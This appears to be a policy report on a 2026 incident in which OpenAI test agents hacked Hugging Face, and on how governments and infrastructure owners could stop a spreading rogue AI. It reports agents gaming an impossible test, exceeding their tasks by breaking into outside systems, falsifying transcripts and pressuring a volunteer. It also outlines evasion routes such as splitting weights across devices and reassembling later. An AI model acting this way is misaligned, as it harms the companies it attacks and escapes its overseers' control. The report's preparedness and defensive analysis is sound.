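Early reports described a single escaped agent. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that OpenAI had never authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack.

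Hugging Face also corrected its account of how long the attack lasted. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered activity covered about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents took under 13 hours there to go from running code on one part of a server to controlling several clusters of servers.

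The July 16 announcement mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. OpenAI's report adds that agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to concern hacking tests.

Both companies initially thought that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many of the agents had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible. They soon worked out how to generate the right answers anyway, but wrongly assumed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them.

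### How two investigations became one

When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about unusual activity in the company's research systems. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the agents' activity internally. The technical report shows that the alarm concerned break-ins at OpenAI, and that those break-ins had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

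Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies identified the source by comparing their findings, apparently without help from any intelligence agency.

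OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of OpenAI's own security tools. On July 20, responders blocked ExploitGym altogether, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By July 25, OpenAI believed it had stopped all training and use of the experimental model that drove most of the attack, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family.

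Other companies were mostly involved because the attack passed through their services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described Modal as a second hacked company, but the agents had broken into an application that one of Modal's customers ran on its platform, and the platform itself was intact. The agents also entered accounts on other services using login details that people had left exposed online. OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners, which suggests that some of them had not noticed.

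### What the police, the White House and CISA did

Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) refers to a report to local police. According to a Reuters account carried by CTech as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI before OpenAI called. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them. The police seem to have had no part in identifying or stopping the agents.

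After OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that he sought redress directly from OpenAI, asking for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defenses and for the details of the hack.

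Schneier, who writes about computer security, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the escape to the Morris worm, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to a conviction under that law. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying to contain its agents. Prosecutors would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in, and letting a test continue after an alarm looks more like carelessness. A civil suit might be easier, since the company that built and supervised the agents is the obvious party to hold liable.

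Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Members of Congress proposed bills, including one for independent security audits and an AI Kill Switch Act. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had not detected the attack as it happened and that safeguards on AI models could also hinder defenders.

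CISA's visible contribution came in late August, when it added a flaw in Artifactory and another in the Linux operating system to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Agents had used both against OpenAI's systems. Federal civilian agencies had to fix the Linux flaw by August 30 and the Artifactory flaw by September 10 (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*). Private owners had no such deadline. The listing could help others who ran the same software, but it came more than six weeks after Hugging Face cut off the agents.

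### Why no US law compelled disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to disclose critical safety incidents. According to Booth, the duty applies only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The attack on Hugging Face was far below that threshold. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have covered the attack, but that the final version was weaker after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

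The California statute is a little broader than Booth's summary. It also covers a loss of control that causes any death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers might have considered whether the deception provision applied, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. But the agents were trying to fool a test's scoring system, and nobody was hurt. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report to a state emergency office, and that office would not necessarily have informed Hugging Face.

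The federal rule on reporting cyber incidents had not taken effect, and in any case it puts the duty to report on the organization attacked, so OpenAI largely decided for itself what to reveal. It invited the METR and Redwood researchers in, set the scope of their investigation, and could remove non-public information from their findings. The researchers took no payment, stood by their conclusions, and found OpenAI forthcoming. They also acknowledged having been aware that they risked discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, which an investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about.

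### Other escapes in 2026

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic had described an earlier case in April, involving its Mythos model. Booth recounts that the company learned of the model's unauthorized access when the model emailed a company researcher who was at lunch in a park. The day before OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal model that had escaped its test environment.

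Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, had the same problem. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. If the state is to use agents to pursue a rogue AI, it will have to contain them better than the institute did in these tests.

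The European Commission may be the first public authority to formally examine the escapes. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

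The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, so it may cover cases that the American thresholds exclude. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to this kind of testing. If the Commission agrees, a developer would have fewer duties while testing a model with its safeguards off than after releasing it with them on.

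### Did OpenAI lose control?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, thought "rogue" was the wrong word. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. On this view, the agents cheated on a test, as AI models often do, and the main failure was OpenAI's weak isolation. The agents' goal supports Woodward, since they were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set.

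Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, replied that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Later evidence supports him. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks, and OpenAI called their behavior misaligned. The agents were rogue for at least five days, from July 8 to July 13, although their only goal was a test score.

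The two readings lead to different remedies. If the agents followed their instructions, better isolation and clearer instructions should mostly solve the problem. If they knowingly exceeded them, developers also have to change how models behave when a task turns out to be impossible, because an agent that is capable enough may find a way out of the next environment too.

### Why the response worked

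The response followed the usual division of labor up to a point, since Hugging Face defended its own systems and left the pursuit to others. But it was OpenAI, the agents' developer, that stopped them, rather than the state. OpenAI could end the attacks by ending the tests because the models kept running on its computers and used outside machines as relays and storage. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out, and six days after it did, agents in OpenAI's tests were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had copied themselves to computers elsewhere, OpenAI could not have stopped them by switching off its own.

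Luck also helped. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, the day before Hugging Face cut off access, for reasons they could not determine, so the attack may already have been fading. The agents were not trying to extort anyone or destroy anything. A different attacker with the same access might have tampered with the models that Hugging Face's customers download.

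Few infrastructure owners could have responded as Hugging Face did. Its engineers could set up a large AI model on their own hardware during an emergency, and they understood the kind of attacker they faced. The two public works employees in Braham could have switched a pump to manual control, but they could hardly have traced the attack to a test at an AI company.

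## Who holds the means to stop a rogue AI that is spreading?

If a rogue AI copied itself to machines belonging to thousands of companies and households, its developer could no longer stop it alone, as OpenAI was able to do with its test agents. Somebody would have to find each copy and shut down the computer it runs on, cut its connections or take away its money. Private companies own most of the equipment for doing this, so a government would depend on them for much of the work.

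### Ways to stop a copy

A rogue AI needs computers, electricity and a network connection, and it may need money to rent more computers. Defenders can try to take away any of these, and the table shows who could do so in the United States. The times are rough estimates, counted from when someone finds a copy of the AI. Finding it may take far longer.

| Means | Who physically controls it | Who may lawfully order it | Time needed |
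|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking accounts | Cloud providers and AI developers | The provider, under its contract with the customer | Minutes |
| Powering down servers | Data-center operators and other owners | The owner; officials only where a statute or court order allows it | Minutes for one building with staff on site |
| Blocking traffic | Internet providers and backbone networks | The provider, on its own network; a court, for seizing domain names | Minutes to hours on one network; days through a court |
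| Cleaning infected machines | The machines' owners; software makers, through updates | The owner; a judge, if federal agents do it remotely | Minutes per machine; weeks or months to prepare a mass operation |
| Freezing funds | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and the issuers of some digital coins | The company, under its own rules; a court | Hours to days; no company can freeze coins that have no central issuer, such as bitcoin, if only the AI holds the keys |
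| Seizing hardware | Whoever occupies the building | A judge, by issuing a warrant to the police | Days in the United States; often months abroad |

Government agents can seize hardware themselves and, with a warrant, clean hijacked machines remotely, as the FBI did with Chinese-controlled routers. They usually need a company to carry out the other four means. Even for cleaning, the most powerful tool may be Microsoft's. The company regularly sends Windows computers a program that removes common malware, and it could reach hundreds of millions of machines within days. A mistake in the program would spread just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024.

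Only a data center's operator can reliably stop its servers immediately. A utility can disconnect the building from the grid, but large data centers have backup generators, often with fuel for a day or more, and some produce their own power. A physical switch on site is safer than a remote one, because an AI that had taken over the building's control system might disable the remote switch. Shutting down the whole building would stop every other customer's work, so the operator would want to switch off only the servers running the AI, if it could identify them.

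Cloud providers have the most direct control, but they may know little about their customers. When someone opens an ordinary account, the main check is whether the payment details work. An AI with a stolen credit card could pass that check, and if it lost the account it could open another with a different company.

An AI's size limits where it can run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. The best gaming graphics cards hold about 32 gigabytes, so running the model at a useful speed would take at least 16 cards with fast links between them. Few households own such a machine, but many data centers do. The largest rogue AIs would therefore run mostly in places with a known operator, while smaller ones could also run on home computers.

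Controls are much closer to ready for data centers than for homes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the technology for restricting AI. They saw no technical obstacle to imposing controls at data centers, including switches that disable chips. They gave the technology for monitoring or restricting consumer computers their lowest grade, which means it lacks even working prototypes.

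### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The research organization RAND has explored how US officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, a third of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. They played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

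In the first half, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

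The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agents could spread further. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

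In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the equipment most at risk, but they did not know which equipment that was or whether the government could shut it down. Lacking anything better, they started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of infrastructure sectors, which covers much of the economy. They recognized that a targeted shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that make, sell and run the equipment, some of them foreign. They also thought the government might need AI companies' help to analyze the attacking model, because those companies employ most of the experts.

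The government's own preparations also had gaps. Players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a way to strike back at the AI. In one run, they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet links they needed to coordinate a response. Players in two runs discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

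The exercise is evidence of what officials and analysts would ask for, but it did not test whether any of it would work. RAND also wrote the scenario, including the discovery that an AI was responsible. But the difficulty of identifying the attacker was realistic. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI contacted it a week after the attack. A government without that information might spend the week preparing to confront the wrong country.

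### Options of last resort

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined more extreme measures. The paper assumed an AI that had spread around the world, or was about to, and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. It considered only measures that the United States might carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, and left out local steps such as cutting power to a data center.

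One option is to explode nuclear warheads at high altitude, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. At full strength, a pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimeter long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth, and many data centers might offer similar protection. Vermeer estimated that covering the contiguous United States at more than three-quarters of full strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

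Nuclear weapons are the only means the government controls entirely, and they are also the hardest to justify using. Their electromagnetic pulse might cripple the power grid, which people would need to keep fighting the AI, while leaving many of the servers intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would require the cooperation of many organizations. A few large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, run the internet's backbone. If all of them stopped announcing routes to the addresses they serve, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably based outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

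Disabling the domain name system, which converts website names into numerical addresses, would probably hurt people more than a rogue AI. An AI could use numerical addresses directly, and names exist mainly for people's convenience. The system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them headquartered in the United States. If those servers stopped, most names would keep working for about a day because other computers store copies of the information.

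Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and technology companies' private cables would still carry some of it.

Any of these shutdowns could interrupt payments, emergency services and infrastructure control. A waterworks that could run offline, as Braham's did after the July attack, would keep pumping, but a grid operator that depended on internet connections might be unable to monitor its equipment. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so responders would still have to remove the copies and coordinate that work without the internet.

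Another proposal is to release "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs. They would have to break into computers and modify themselves to survive there. Ideally they would contain an off switch, but the AI might find and use it. Even if they worked, they would slow down legitimate users as well as the AI.

Vermeer concluded that none of the existing options was likely to be reliable. AI tools looked more promising but remained highly speculative. If governments and companies planned together before a crisis, they could use less damaging local and regional measures. Private owners control most of these measures.

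### What the response plans ask of each group

Several research groups have begun to plan for such a crisis, but they differ widely in how much attention they give infrastructure owners. The RAND Europe report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) concentrates on developers and governments. It recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain their models, decide in advance how to escalate an alarm, and practice doing so. It also recommends that governments track computing power and consider requiring developers to report incidents. The report warns that failures could spread through infrastructure, but its main recommendations give infrastructure owners no specific role.

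*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a warning system rather than a response plan. It describes seven signs of trouble, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Its warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for an emergency in which control has failed and harm is widespread. The report proposes that companies and officials should agree on what to do at each level before a crisis.

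The OpenAI incident would be hard to place on this scale. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. But they broke into real companies, acquired resources without permission and falsified some of their transcripts. Those actions fit level 4, which covers strategic concealment and measurable harm. A warning system needs a clear rule for agents that escape a test, because the first serious incident may well begin that way.

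*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) goes furthest in matching the response to the danger. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, it proposes automatic circuit breakers like the rules that halt stock trading when prices plunge. When an AI actively resists control, the paper proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, each requiring approval from a higher political level.

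The mildest measures affect at most one data center, and a developer may be able to carry them out alone. More serious incidents would justify shutting down groups of data centers or parts of the network. In the worst case, governments would cut power and industrial production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse. As a rule of thumb, Gruetzemacher suggests using a measure only when the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the measure would cause. This test is sensible, but officials may be unable to estimate either kind of damage early in an incident.

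A contained AI could return once restrictions were lifted. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news reports that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI. The pieces would be easy to hide, because a 500-gigabyte model divided among 10,000 devices would take up only 50 megabytes on each, about as much as a short video. The authorities would therefore have to remove or disable dormant copies before restoring normal service, or keep some restrictions in place indefinitely.

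The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the fullest account of what private companies would do. Its May 2026 report, which Just Security discusses, concerns AI systems that could carry out cyber operations as capably as a sophisticated criminal group. The institute wants cloud providers and financial companies to check customers more carefully, including AI agents. Cloud providers could slow or suspend suspicious accounts on early evidence and save physical shutdowns for stronger evidence. Internet providers could isolate infected networks. Governments would fund research and help poorer defenders, such as local utilities and hospitals.

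The institute estimated that such systems might become feasible between 2028 and 2030, assuming that AI abilities would keep doubling every seven or eight months. That estimate may be too late, because METR, the evaluator that helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete has recently been doubling roughly every four months.

| Plan | AI developers | Infrastructure owners | Government |
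|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Prepare containment measures, set escalation rules and hold exercises | No specific role in the main recommendations | Track computing power, protect whistleblowers and consider mandatory reporting |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Watch for signs of lost control and agree on responses to each warning level | No separate role | Use the same warning levels to prepare a response |
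| Gruetzemacher | Stop incidents confined to one facility | Install automatic circuit breakers and physical shutdown switches | Approve wider shutdowns and prepare food and power supplies for them |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Protect model weights, limit access to dangerous abilities and share early warnings | Utilities strengthen their defenses; cloud, internet and financial companies cut off rogue agents | Fund research, help poorer defenders and organize takedowns with other countries |

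Gruetzemacher's plan depends most on owners in severe cases, when they would have to shut down data centers, networks and power plants. The paper does not specify which official would approve each step or how the order would reach the people who carry it out. It also leaves out detection. Responders would need to know whether they faced an accident or an AI that was resisting them before choosing between a circuit breaker and escalation.

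### Does the pursuit need agents?

Pursuing a rogue AI involves finding its copies, deciding what to do about them, and acting. Agentic AI clearly helps with only some of this work.

Locating copies may be the hardest part. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discuss the challenges of detecting autonomous cyber operations in a separate paper. A cloud provider might see an odd rental, a bank an odd payment, and a power company an attempted break-in, but none of them might have enough evidence to recognize the AI. If the copies communicate through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, an internet provider can see only that a machine is using Tor. One researcher estimated that a defender who spent about $80,000 a month running parts of the network would have a 90 percent chance of locating a particular hidden server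 within a month. This might be worthwhile for a server that coordinates the other copies, but it would be far too slow and expensive for thousands of them.

Non-agentic software can search company records for unusual rentals, payments and transfers of very large files. Decoys may also help, since AI attackers in one experiment directed about 90 percent of their commands at fake systems. Even an agent with read-only access could follow up leads faster than a human analyst, for example by comparing records from several companies and requesting the next record it needs.

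People can make the decisions if they have prepared for them. A cloud provider could agree in advance to suspend any account running a file that matches a known rogue model, then use a fixed rule to do so within seconds. People should decide whether to disconnect a hospital's data center, because that means weighing patients' safety against the danger from the AI. An AI agent could list which services would fail but should not have the authority to switch them off.

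Defenders need to act fast, but they do not always need an agent to do so. If the AI doubles its number of copies every 12 hours, defenders who clean up once a day must remove more than three-quarters of the copies each time to reduce their number, because the survivors quadruple before the next cleanup. If they clean up every hour, removing about 6 percent each time is enough. Growth would slow as the AI ran out of suitable computers, but early on, frequent action would matter more than catching every copy at once.

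A simple script can work that fast if the copies are alike and accept the same commands, as the machines in past botnets did. But a rogue AI might set up each copy differently and patch the flaw it used to get in. A defender trying to enter those machines from outside would then need a new method for each one, and agents have their clearest advantage at this task.

A data-center operator can disconnect a server, and a household can unplug a computer, without breaking into the machine or knowing how the AI has defended itself. If no one can reach the household, its internet provider can often block the connection until someone cleans the machine. Blocking cuts off innocent customers, possibly including their emergency telephone line, but it changes nothing on their computers. The more owners and providers cooperate, the less the state needs agents that can break into machines.

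### State-run hunting agents

Some owners would refuse to help, and others could not be identified. For their machines, Vermeer considered a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread from computer to computer, find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The strongest argument for such a system is that it could adapt as quickly as its target. It might also have more computing power, because a government could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to rely on stolen or rented machines.

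Vermeer classifies the hunter as "tool AI", meaning narrow AI with its agency removed or restricted. The label fits poorly, because a program that breaks into unfamiliar computers, stays there and outwits an opponent is pursuing a goal through its own chain of actions. Vermeer acknowledges that, as a result, a tightly controlled hunter might lose to a rogue AI that has no such limits. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape control.

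Such an escape could be worse than the one at OpenAI, because the government would have built the hunter to enter other people's computers and survive there. If the rogue AI captured a hunter, it would gain working attack tools and perhaps access to every machine the hunter had entered. An off switch would help the government stop its own agent, but the rogue AI could try to trigger the switch. The UK's AI Security Institute has already had trouble containing agents in tests, and a hunter would have to operate outside a test environment.

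A hunter could also delete a legitimate copy of the model by mistake. Many companies might be running one, particularly if the developer had released the weights publicly. The hunter would have to distinguish a hospital's AI assistant from a rogue copy on the hospital's server, perhaps while the rogue AI was trying to make them look alike.

Gruetzemacher suggests that it would be safer for defenders to contain the AI first and only then use a hunter to remove what is left. Once providers have cut the links between copies, the hunter no longer has to outpace the AI. People would have time to examine the hunter's findings and approve each deletion, so it could work with much less freedom. But containment might have to last for weeks, and the public might not tolerate that.

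For now, state-run agents are better used to find copies of a rogue AI and pass their locations to owners, providers and police. Such an agent would stay on government computers and work from records that companies had lawfully shared. It couldn't stop a copy on a machine whose owner refused to act, but its failure would be much less dangerous than the escape of a self-copying agent built to hunt rogue AIs. Governments may build more aggressive agents anyway. Just Security describes a shift in cyber policy toward using autonomous agents for both defense and disruption, and notes that states have strong incentives to develop them. A government that already had such an agent for use against foreign rivals would be tempted to use it against a rogue AI too.

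### Copies on foreign machines

A rogue AI could spread to computers in many countries. American cloud companies run data centers abroad and can close accounts there from the United States, subject to local law, but they cannot close accounts at a Chinese or Russian provider. Formal requests for another country's police to seize a server often take months. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no country could handle a widely distributed AI without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty, and lists the missing discussion of international coordination among the paper's main limitations.

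The effects of a partial takedown might not last long. Suppose the United States and its allies removed 90 percent of the copies, and the rest survived in countries that did nothing. If the number again doubled every 12 hours, it would return to its original level in about 40 hours, unless the defenders had also closed the routes by which the AI spread. Hardening by infrastructure owners would therefore matter even after a largely successful takedown, because the surviving copies would have fewer places to spread.

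Sending a hunting agent abroad would be risky. It would be a foreign intrusion, and the receiving government would see it as one. Officials might be unable to tell the agent from the rogue AI, or might suspect that the United States was using the emergency as cover for spying. They could also want to capture a copy of the rogue AI instead of deleting it, since the weights of an advanced model would be valuable.

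Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted to set up a channel to China for discussing a rogue AI before a crisis began. The simplest agreement would have each country remove copies from its own territory and tell the others how to recognize them. No country would have to let foreign agents into its networks. But each government would still need its country's data centers, internet providers and banks to act, and the AI could keep spreading from whichever country was slowest.

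## Can the state order a shutdown, and what checks such a power?

Governments can already order some infrastructure owners to take emergency measures, but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a law written for shutting down a rogue AI. Under existing laws, an official mostly gives the order and leaves the owner to carry it out, since the owner knows which equipment to switch off and what else depends on it. US law works this way for the power grid. Australian law does so for infrastructure in general, and as a last resort lets government staff do the work themselves. US and UK lawmakers have proposed extending such powers to AI.

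### Emergency orders for the US grid

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the secretary of energy give orders to power companies in a grid security emergency. The president must first declare the emergency in writing. The cause can be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack, and it must be seriously harming the reliability of the high-voltage grid or about to do so.

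The secretary may then order, without a hearing, whatever measures are needed to protect or restore the grid. The orders can go to any owner, user or operator of the grid's critical parts. A company's own engineers would carry out the order, which might be to keep a certain power plant running, cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, or disconnect a control room from outside networks.

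An order lasts at most 15 days, and the president must make a new written finding each time the secretary renews it. The president must also notify Congress promptly. If time allows, the secretary must consult the industry, other agencies, and the authorities in Canada and Mexico, whose grids connect to the American one. A company that breaks a grid reliability rule by obeying an order has not committed a violation, and it can recover some of its costs. No president appears to have declared such an emergency, though companies and officials have rehearsed the procedure in GridEx, an industry exercise held every two years.

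These orders could help defend the grid against a rogue AI, but they are poorly suited to stopping one elsewhere. The secretary could perhaps order a utility to cut power to a data center if that was necessary to protect the grid, but backup generators would keep the servers running. The statute also describes a cyberattack as a "malicious act". An AI that damaged the grid while trying to get a high test score might have no malice, so a company that objected to an order could argue that the statute didn't apply.

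### Australia's power to step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers many more kinds of owner, including power companies, hospitals, banks and data centers. Parliament added emergency powers in 2021. The home affairs minister can use them if a serious incident affects critical infrastructure, there is a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defense or national security, and no other law offers a practical response.

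The Australian government can first demand information from an owner. If the owner is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, the government can direct it to take an action such as disconnecting a server. Refusing is punishable by up to two years in prison. If a direction would not work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to step in. Its staff may then enter the premises, change or remove software, and disconnect computers from the network.

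The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree before the agency steps in. The minister authorizing the action must find it proportionate and technically feasible, and must normally consult the owner first. Each authorization lasts at most 20 days. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, oversees what the agency does. No judge has to approve the action beforehand, and Parliament excluded these decisions from the simplest form of court review, but a company can still ask a court to decide whether the minister acted lawfully.

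Technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, opposed the step-in power when the government proposed it. They argued that outsiders unfamiliar with a complicated cloud system could make an incident worse. The government does not appear to have used the power. After large data thefts from the telephone company Optus and the insurer Medibank in 2022, Clare O'Neil, then the responsible minister, called the law "bloody useless" because it offered little help with the consequences of a breach. In 2024, Parliament widened the power to give directions but kept the step-in power limited to cyber incidents.

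Australia's law fits a rogue AI better than the American grid law does. If an AI attacked a power company from an Australian data center, the government could direct both the company and the data center. The agency may not use the step-in power to strike back at the attacker, so its staff would stay inside Australian owners' systems and do the owners' work for them. They would need other powers to pursue the AI abroad.

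### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House, would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, order an AI company to slow or shut down its system. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the attack on Hugging Face.

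The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions. It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. CISA would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

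Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Any of four events counts, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
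- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Only one of the four requires anyone to suffer harm. A customer-service agent that secretly gave itself permission to approve refunds might count as a loss of control, because the definition includes changing safety restrictions or operating rules without authorization.

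After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence and determining that an incident has occurred, the secretary can order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must save the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then verifies compliance, by inspection if necessary. The secretary must report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

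The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not address whether the court may suspend the order while it considers the case, though appeals courts can normally do that. The order has no expiry date, so an AI company would stay shut down until the secretary or a court changed the order. By comparison, a grid order lapses after 15 days and an Australian authorization after 20.

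A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, and up to $2 million for other violations. The $20 million fine is heavy for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold. But a company earning $50 billion a year from its models takes in about $137 million a day, and could lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. The break-even point is about $7.3 billion a year in model revenue, ignoring any savings from turning the model off. For the largest companies, the more serious threat is that the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

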